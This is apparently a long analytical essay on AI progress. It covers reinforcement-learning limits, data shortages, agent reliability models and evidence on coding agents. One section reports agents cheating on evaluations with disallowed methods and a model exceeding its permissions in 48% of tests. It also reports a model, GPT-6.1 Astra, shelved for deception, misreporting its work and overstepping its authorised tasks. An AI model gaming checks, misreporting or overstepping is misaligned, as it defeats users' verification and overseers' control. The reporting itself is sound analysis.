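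Task difficulty matters because many versions of the method compare each attempt with the average of its group. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, there is no difference to learn from. When the model succeeds half the time, more than 99% of groups contain both passes and failures. At a 1% or 99% success rate, only about 8% do. Tasks therefore become much less useful once the model nearly always passes them, and the developer must keep finding harder ones.

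Learning from pass-or-fail results takes much more computation when tasks are long. Each result carries at most one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), whether the attempt took ten thousand tokens or a million, and it doesn't show which step caused a failure. Suppose short attempts take 10,000 tokens and succeed half the time, while long ones take a million tokens and succeed 1% of the time. Eight short attempts use 80,000 tokens and nearly always include both a success and a failure to compare. Getting such a comparison on the long task takes about 100 million tokens on average, some 1,300 times as many.

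Developers can reduce this problem by checking intermediate steps or by starting the model from half-finished work. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. Time horizons have passed 16 hours, so it has not stopped progress on long tasks that a computer can score. But intermediate checks take work to build, and for many projects nobody knows the right intermediate steps in advance.

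The published results on how far this training scales are mixed. On OpenAI's o1 graphs, the score rises from 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in training. If each further hundredfold increase improved the odds of success by the same factor, the score would reach about 88% and then 97%. The curve would flatten mainly because no score can exceed 100%. A flat curve can therefore mean that the tasks have become too easy, in which case a developer could restore progress by supplying harder ones.

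A more worrying possibility is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce occasionally. If the model never produces a correct attempt, there is nothing to reinforce. Epoch AI cites early evidence on this from Yue and colleagues (2025), who compared reasoning training with distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's answers. If this limit is real, progress still depends on pre-training, and so partly on text. Epoch AI considers the question unsettled, since synthetic data can draw on more than a model has already learned.

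The shortage of tasks should shift laboratories' spending toward data. Laboratories have so far spent far less on data than on compute, and Epoch AI expects the balance to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck. It also expects difficult problems with easily verified solutions to become especially valuable when they train economically useful skills. AI systems may help produce this training material. Chan and colleagues count better synthetic data and training environments (the tasks, tools and checks used to train a model) among the software advances that automated research could produce. But a model that writes its own tests can repeat its own mistakes in them.

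### Whether better methods can make the data last

Algorithmic efficiency could also offset a shortage. Anson Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it makes each training token more useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that this implies data would not become a bottleneck. But they also cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that data could hold back capabilities and that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

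The two views lead to different predictions for when the supply of good data stops improving. If researchers have mainly found better ways to learn from a given text, those methods will keep working on existing text, whereas progress that came mainly from better text depends on people or models continuing to supply it. The two kinds of progress are hard to separate. Better web filters, for example, produced better training data, which supports Millidge, but they did so from pages already on the web, which fits Ho's view equally well. Training old model designs on new datasets, and new designs on old ones, would test the two views more directly.

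Villalobos and colleagues suggest that gains in data efficiency could make up for the end of new text. The compute that language models need to reach the same performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. If that saving came entirely from learning more per token, the need for text would also fall 2.5-fold a year, slightly more than the 2.4-fold annual growth in training sets. If it came equally from smaller models and less text, the need for text would fall only 1.6-fold a year.

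Even if the higher figure is right, progress could slow, because its recent pace came from both growing datasets and better efficiency. If datasets stopped growing, efficiency gains could keep models improving, but efficiency would have to improve faster than it does now to maintain that pace.

### Where checks are cheap

In mathematics and programming, a computer can verify a formal proof or run a program's tests within seconds or minutes. A computer can also check who won a game, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. Chan and colleagues add AI research to this group because agents can change a training method, run it and measure the result. The shortage of human text may therefore do little to slow the feedback loop inside AI laboratories, at least for improvements that show up in small, quick experiments.

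In biology, Chan and colleagues expect advances to rely more on feedback from the real world, which can be slower, noisier and more expensive. A one-minute test can give more than 500,000 results a year on a single machine, while a week-long laboratory experiment gives 52. If the outcome varies by chance, researchers must repeat the experiment several times before they can trust the answer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on a database of structures that scientists had already determined by experiment. For many other molecules, researchers still have to collect the data.

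AI models could act as judges where no automatic test exists. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI argued that reviewing a research paper or a story is often easier than writing one, so a model might learn from another model's verdicts. This could extend synthetic data well beyond mathematics and code. But these judges are imperfect, and training against them can reward work that only looks good. In its November tests, METR found weakness on tasks that call for judgement, which is consistent with this concern.

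Management is among the tasks with the poorest feedback. The results of a hiring decision or a new strategy may take years to appear, and by then competitors, customers and the wider economy have changed too. A company also cannot rerun the same year with eight different decisions, the way a training program can try eight versions of a piece of code.

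## Why agents that usually succeed still fail too often

Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100) and a 300-step task only 5% of the time. To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage instead of 1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Correcting half of its mistakes would raise it to 61%. Repairing more mistakes can help as much as making fewer. Coding agents have an advantage here because they can run a program's tests after each change. But some mistakes are irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.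 Others go unnoticed because the agent misunderstood the assignment at the start, so every later step looks right to it.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. An agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, where minutes measure how long a human would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, each agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, and the half-life equals its 50% time horizon, T50:

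success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's success rate, which is why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The rule also gives the horizon at any other success rate p as T50 × ln p ÷ ln 0.5. For 80% success, the multiplier is 0.322, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 3.9 hours. For 99%, the multiplier is about 1/69, and the horizon shrinks to about 10 minutes.

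Ord found that this one-parameter rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes.

### Where the measurements disagree

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. That is close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. METR first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09.

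People do not fit the constant-hazard rule either. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. A 12-hour task is eight times as long, so under a constant hazard they would succeed 0.4% of the time (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip). They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

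success rate = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the overall length of task the agent can manage. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37, which implies that they succeed on 22% of those 12-hour tasks, in line with the data. Newer AI models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

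This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to drop the assumption that the hazard rate is constant. With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, compared with 0.05 for the human κ. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, so Ord had expected its κ to be closer to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AI models. Ord was puzzled and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

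### Difficulty and the shape of the curve

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and this alone can make the hazard seem to fall. For example, an agent might have a constant hazard on every task, but with a half-life of one hour on half of them and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would drop to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about three hours. The ratio of these times is 0.22, instead of the 0.32 that a single constant hazard would give, because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind.

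Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon on METR's curve, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Hamilton's finding that κ is below 1 therefore does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. It could simply mean that human time is a rough measure of how hard a task is for an AI system.

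METR's method contributes as well, because METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve instead of measuring each separately. The curve is an S-shape on a logarithmic time axis:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T50)^β)

The 80% horizon is then always T50 × 4^(−1/β), where T50 is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If a model solves a few surprisingly long tasks and fails some short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can raise the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons correspond to a β of only 0.58. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty changed 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

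The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. The table below shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success.

| Success rate | Half-life model | METR's type of curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 1.3 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 37 seconds |

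There isn't yet enough data to tell which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and METR's for another seven. He estimates that comparing the two curves at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks, but METR's suite has only 228. Much useful work depends on 99% horizons, which Ord concludes are deeply uncertain.

If horizons keep growing, low reliability only delays the use of agents for a given task. To complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 69 hours under the half-life model, which is about six doublings after the 50% horizon reaches one hour. Under the Weibull curve it needs roughly 1,160 hours, or ten doublings. Going from 50% to 99% success on one-hour tasks would therefore take one and a half to two and a half years at METR's recent doubling time of 89 days, or about three and a half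 to six years if horizons double every seven months. It would take seven to twelve years if they double every fourteen months, as Whitfill and colleagues would expect after a halving of compute growth.

### Average success and consistency

An agent with a 50% success rate might always complete half of its tasks and never complete the rest, or it might have an even chance on each task. The first kind is much easier to work with because users can learn which tasks to give it. Retrying a failed task helps only with the second kind.

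The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. This measure distinguishes agents that sometimes fail at any task from agents that always fail at the same ones. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time. If it always completes the same nine tasks out of ten, its pass^8 is still 90%. The similar-looking pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, so more attempts never lower it.

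METR's agents behave more like the first kind. When METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, the agent either always passed or always failed in 83% of cases, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent. Another study found that the horizon at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, so 12 hours becomes about five. It would be four times shorter if the half-life model held equally for every task, and no shorter if luck played no role.

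Zhao also uses repeated runs to test whether the hazard changes within a task. In METR's older data, the results for all five leading models suggest that it does not fall. In the newer data, none of ten leading models gives a clear result when Zhao includes only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The analysis relies on several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. The results still cast doubt on the idea that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is unlikely to fail later.

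### Other kinds of reliability

Success rates leave out several things that matter to anyone who relies on an agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to measure four of them:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, each time it does a task.
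- Robustness is whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence is informative. A calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm results.

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and on τ-bench, a set of requests such as refunds and booking changes. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random, and asked agents to rate their own confidence after finishing.

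Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* cites figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models. In that version, accuracy on GAIA rose by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, but the consistency calculation contained an error, so the exact gap is doubtful.

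Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled failing tools well, yet many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Agents also remained poor at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse at this on GAIA than their predecessors. Even a well-calibrated agent can lack this ability. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't identify the failures from its confidence reports.

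Part of the flat trend may come from how the team scores consistency. If p is the share of successful attempts at a task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0, so a model that improves from the first to the second scores worse on consistency, although most users would prefer it. This could help explain why small models often scored as well as large ones or better. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that large models vary more between attempts because they can solve a task in more ways.

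The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and the team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, the researchers call their findings tentative but hope they help explain why agents have affected the economy only gradually while their benchmark scores have risen rapidly.

### What checking costs

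When people review an agent's work before using it, its mistakes waste time but do little other damage. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite being unreliable. They argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but not an acceptable replacement for a person. But reviewing takes work. They cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking.

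Consider a task that takes an employee 60 minutes. An agent does it first at negligible cost, and the employee checks the result and redoes the task if it is wrong. With a success rate p and a checking time c, the employee spends on average:

c + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

The table compares a 10-minute check, a 50-minute check and no check. It assumes that every check catches every failure, and that an unchecked failure takes 40 hours to fix.

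| Agent's success rate | 10-minute check | 50-minute check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22 minutes | 62 minutes | 480 minutes |
| 95% | 13 minutes | 53 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 99% | 11 minutes | 51 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 minutes |

When a check takes 50 minutes, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time wastes the employee's time, and even a perfect agent would save only 10 minutes out of 60. Large savings come only when the employee can stop checking, which in this example becomes worthwhile once the success rate passes about 98%. With the 10-minute check, skipping it is worthwhile only above 99.6%, but by then the agent already saves most of the hour. As the success rate rises, the benefit can therefore stay small for a long time and then increase suddenly.

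That moment could come sooner if agents got better at telling their failures from their successes, but progress on this has been weak. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time and marks a fifth of its results as doubtful, including nine out of ten of its failures. If the employee gives only those results the 50-minute check, the average time lost per task is about 25 minutes, compared with 53 for checking everything and 120 for checking nothing.

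When a computer can test each result, an unreliable agent can retry until one passes. If the agent has an even chance on each attempt, eight attempts produce at least one success 99.6% of the time. But the number of attempts needed grows quickly with task length. Under the half-life model, a task three times as long as the 50% horizon takes eight attempts on average, and one ten times as long takes about a thousand. Retrying also doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails. Where good automatic tests don't exist, a person has to review every attempt, and even in software, people review much of the code that passes.

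### When passing the check is not success

Some agents pass a check without doing the task properly. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup, including the use of methods the task didn't allow. The table shows the model's time horizon under each way of scoring those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
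|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. This may be too low, since the model might have succeeded honestly on some of the attempts where it cheated. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust. It believed the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

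For a user, cheating is worse than an ordinary failure because it makes the check less informative. Passing tests is normally good evidence that code works. But if the agent may have aimed to pass the tests instead of doing the task, someone also has to examine how it got the result, and the 10-minute check in the example above becomes more like the 50-minute one.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

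OpenAI appeared to make progress on a related problem with its next flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A score of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that oversteps 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without overstepping. An agent may also behave differently in situations the test does not cover. A few days after the release, OpenAI updated *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

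The next version did worse. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

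Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing complex work and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Persistence can raise an agent's time horizon by helping it complete longer tasks, but it can also lead the agent to treat a restriction as another obstacle. A model's measured capability can therefore improve while it becomes less suitable for unsupervised work.

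The setback lasted only about seven weeks. OpenAI used the time to establish stronger safeguards and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). One delay of this length would barely show in a yearly trend. Unreliability would slow progress much more if each new model took longer to repair than the last, or if customers still had to check everything the repaired models did.

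## Agents that work in narrow domains but not in general software work

An agent's reliability may depend on how clearly someone can define success as well as on how long the task is. In one future without an intelligence explosion, agents therefore become dependable on closed tasks with automatic checks, such as fixing a fault that a test can detect or making a program run faster. But no company can leave them in charge of a large codebase (all the code behind a product) for years.

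Suppose a shop wants customers to be able to cancel their orders, but the request doesn't cover orders that have already shipped or that the shop has partly refunded. The right answer may depend on an accounting rule, or on a conversation two years ago that nobody wrote down. A test can catch a crash but can't check a requirement that nobody has stated. The new code also has to stay easy to change, and it may take months to find out whether it does.

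### When narrow skill would be enough for an explosion

This weakness would prevent an intelligence explosion only if AI research needs the skills that agents lack. Some of it does, since the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but could not answer the research questions. Other research has a measurable target, such as training a model to the same accuracy with fewer calculations. If enough progress comes from such research, AI systems could speed up AI research even if they still couldn't maintain a shop's ordering software.

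Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capability, which a system needs to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which it needs for useful work in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. Gains in algorithmic efficiency can therefore speed up further gains, regardless of broad capability.

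Whether broad capability speeds up too depends on the pass-through, which is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in efficiency. The condition is:

s + n + p > 1

Here s is the direct effect of past efficiency gains on the rate of new discoveries. The strength of the narrow loop, n, is the extra discovery that comes from AI systems getting better at research, and p is the percentage change in the pass-through for each 1% gain in efficiency. Efficiency growth accelerates if s + n is above 1, but if the pass-through falls as efficiency rises, p is negative and growth in broad capability can slow down.

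For example, suppose s + n is 1.2 and p is −0.3. Once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, it is growing 2.5 times as fast as at the start (100^0.2), but the pass-through has fallen to a quarter of its original value (100^−0.3). Broad capability is then growing at only 63% of its original rate, even though progress inside the laboratories looks like an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues think the pass-through could fall if ordinary scaling makes AI better than people at optimising algorithms but a lack of data holds back other practical skills. When they use a single measure of capability, their best guess for p is about zero, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by nearly the same amount each time training compute has grown by a given factor. This estimate is of little help here because the index mostly reflects tasks that are easy to check, so a growing gap in other skills might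 not show up in it.

They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they admit that their dividing line between the two is too clean. A narrow acceleration would probably cover much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research. It could also spread if, for example, an agent that was only trying to raise a benchmark score discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Or agents might find many small optimisations but none of the breakthroughs that would make models good at unfamiliar work. The easy gains would then run out, and the acceleration would end without an intelligence explosion.

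### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Some of the best evidence for this scenario comes from reading agents' code instead of only running it. In August 2025 METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time. METR then examined 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project without further work.

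| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the main function, the attempts that passed the tests had roughly the same problems as those that failed. This suggests that passing was weak evidence of good work in other respects, though four attempts are too few to show this firmly.

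The agent's work was still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish an attempt that had passed the tests, compared with 1.3 hours to do the average task from scratch. These are rough guesses by METR's reviewers, not by the projects' maintainers. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and the agent had simple tools and no chance to respond to comments. A reminder to write documentation might have fixed some of the faults.

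METR later made a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from Python projects that laboratories have often used to advertise their coding models. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a project's code, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the PRs that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. A score of 60% might therefore mean that only about 30% of the agent's changes were good enough to merge. METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025.

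Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark to measure whether code is good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks, written by open-source maintainers who spent more than 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it breaks any rule the maintainer considers essential, even if the program works.

In one task, an agent had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program printed exactly the right text, but the solution broke an essential rule because if a programmer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

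The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. This implies roughly 87% on the easiest third, 55% on the middle third and 13% on the hardest. Agents can therefore write good code on some tasks, but the quality falls steeply as tasks get harder.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results, and a language model grades the work on some of the criteria. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a newer version of the benchmark, in which an agent scores zero if it looks up the solution online. METR excluded several attempts from its 18-task study for the same reason.

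### Larger changes with precise instructions

Agents can also struggle when a task is large, even if the requirements are clear. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, created 200 tasks by removing features from existing Python programs and asking agents to write them again. They built each task as follows:

1. They ran the tests for one feature and recorded which functions the program used.
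2. They deleted the functions that belonged to that feature and kept those that other features needed.
3. They checked that the rest of the program still worked and that the tests for the missing feature now failed.
4. They gave the agent a description of the feature and the exact names, inputs and outputs of the functions it had to write.

The table shows how much larger these tasks are than those in SWE-bench. The sizes are averages, and the FeatureBench figures are for tasks in which the agent extends an existing program.

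| | SWE-bench | FeatureBench |
|---|---|---|
| Length of instructions | 195 words | 4,818 words |
| Code in the reference solution | 33 lines | 790 lines |
| Files involved | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 11.0% |

On the projects that appear in both benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks. One failed test out of about 60 is enough to fail a task, but the model's code also passed only 43% of the individual tests for the new features. The model often used names it had never defined in the file where it was working, or guessed what another file contained instead of opening it.

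On a sample of 30 tasks, letting agents see the tests raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 10% to 60% and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20% to 63%. Some of this gain may come from code that fits the tests too closely. Still, it seems these agents could write much of the code but lacked a precise way to tell when it was right. This fits the scenario well, although the models are from late 2025 and these two did not run at their highest reasoning settings.

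### Whether agents save developers time

Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) but believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

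METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours alone. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so METR could not tell how much time a task had taken.

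The first trial is therefore poor evidence about the tools of late 2026. The developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests that it helps them, but the first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Neither trial tested whether an agent could do the whole job without a developer.

### What coding agents do in 2026

The strongest evidence against the scenario is how much software AI systems already write. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and Google's comparable figure is 75%. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

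But writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and an agent does 80% of that without creating other work, the engineer saves 24% of the week. The other 70% goes on deciding what to build, reading other people's code, reviewing changes and talking to colleagues. Lines of code also measure progress poorly, because a model can write 200 lines where 50 would do. The share of code that agents write shows that they have become part of ordinary software work, but not that they could do it alone.

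The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is harder to dismiss because it shows that agents don't always fail on large codebases. Porting means rewriting existing software for a different language or system, and AI agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days. A person reviewing 500 lines an hour would need about 27 working weeks just to read that much code.

But a port is an unusually well-specified task. The old program shows what the new one should do in almost every situation, so agents can compare the two and correct any differences. The Bun port is therefore strong evidence that size alone no longer stops agents, but much weaker evidence that they can decide what a program should do. In early 2026, a METR staff member similarly noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that agents had already written a web browser and a compiler, tasks that would each take a person weeks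 or months but had very precise specifications. On METR's less precisely specified tasks of more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 out of 19 at least once but only four reliably.

The same post gives a reason why agents may not need an enormous time horizon to take responsibility for a large project. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month's work, and almost every project that takes years consists of smaller pieces. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some could plan the project and others could do the pieces, using written records in place of one person's memory.

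The author doubts that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project into independent pieces might take two months, because someone has to understand the whole project. "Consistently" is also a demanding condition. Under the half-life model, an agent that completes 80-hour tasks nine times out of ten needs a 50% horizon of about 530 hours. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, agents would reach that in about 15 months at METR's recent doubling time of 89 days, or in 2.7 years at the average pace since 2019.

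### Why coding benchmarks keep falling

Agents have also reached high scores on one coding benchmark after another. Zhou and colleagues note that the best score on SWE-bench rose from below 10% to over 70% within a year. The Kotlin programming language project tests agents on realistic engineering tasks (Kotlin, 2026). In November 2026 the best combination of agent and model, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, solved 75.3% of them, at an average cost of 84 cents and in about nine minutes per task. At that price, an agent can be worth trying first on almost any task where its work can be checked well, even if it fails a quarter of the time.

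Scores on the older benchmarks are less informative than they seem. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole set, so even a perfect programmer might score well below 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

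OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and traces them to the way people work on open-source projects. Developers often settle the details of a change in long discussions, which the written description leaves out. They then write tests for that particular change, and the tests can reject other solutions that work equally well.

Overly strict tests make agents look worse than they are, while familiar problems and a lack of quality checks make them look better. The rise from under 10% to over 70% is too large to come from bad tests alone, but a difference of a few points between recent models means little.

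Mathematics is an even clearer example of success on a closed task. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a corrected set of problems. FrontierMath is narrow because each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, but a narrow domain can still include some of the hardest intellectual work people do.

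### More code, but not as much more software

If agents could take over whole projects, a large increase in code should lead to a similar increase in finished software, but so far it has not. AI raised pull requests to 2.09 times the comparison level, according to an estimate by He and colleagues, but a pull request is only a proposed change to the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a rise of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases, the versions made available to users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

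This gap could arise if AI speeds up coding but not the other work a release requires, such as planning, review and testing. In that case, if coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and releases become 1.3 times as frequent, coding must originally have taken about 36% of the total time. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as frequent. For a larger increase, agents would have to do the other work too.

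This calculation uses the highest estimate of coding activity, and other factors could explain part of the gap. Developers may put more changes into each release, or use AI for experiments they never meant to publish. They may also need time to reorganise their work around agents, in which case the gap will shrink even if the models don't improve. The download figures are harder to interpret, because publishing more programs doesn't create more users with time to try them.

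### Ruthenis's sceptical case

Thane Ruthenis argued early and forcefully in *A Bear Case* (2025) that agents would remain narrow. He predicted that reinforcement learning would turn language models into reliable tools for particular tasks, but that their skills would not carry over to areas where results are hard to check. In his view, a model can solve problems that resemble ones solved in its training data, but may fail at a very similar problem that any person with the same skill could solve.

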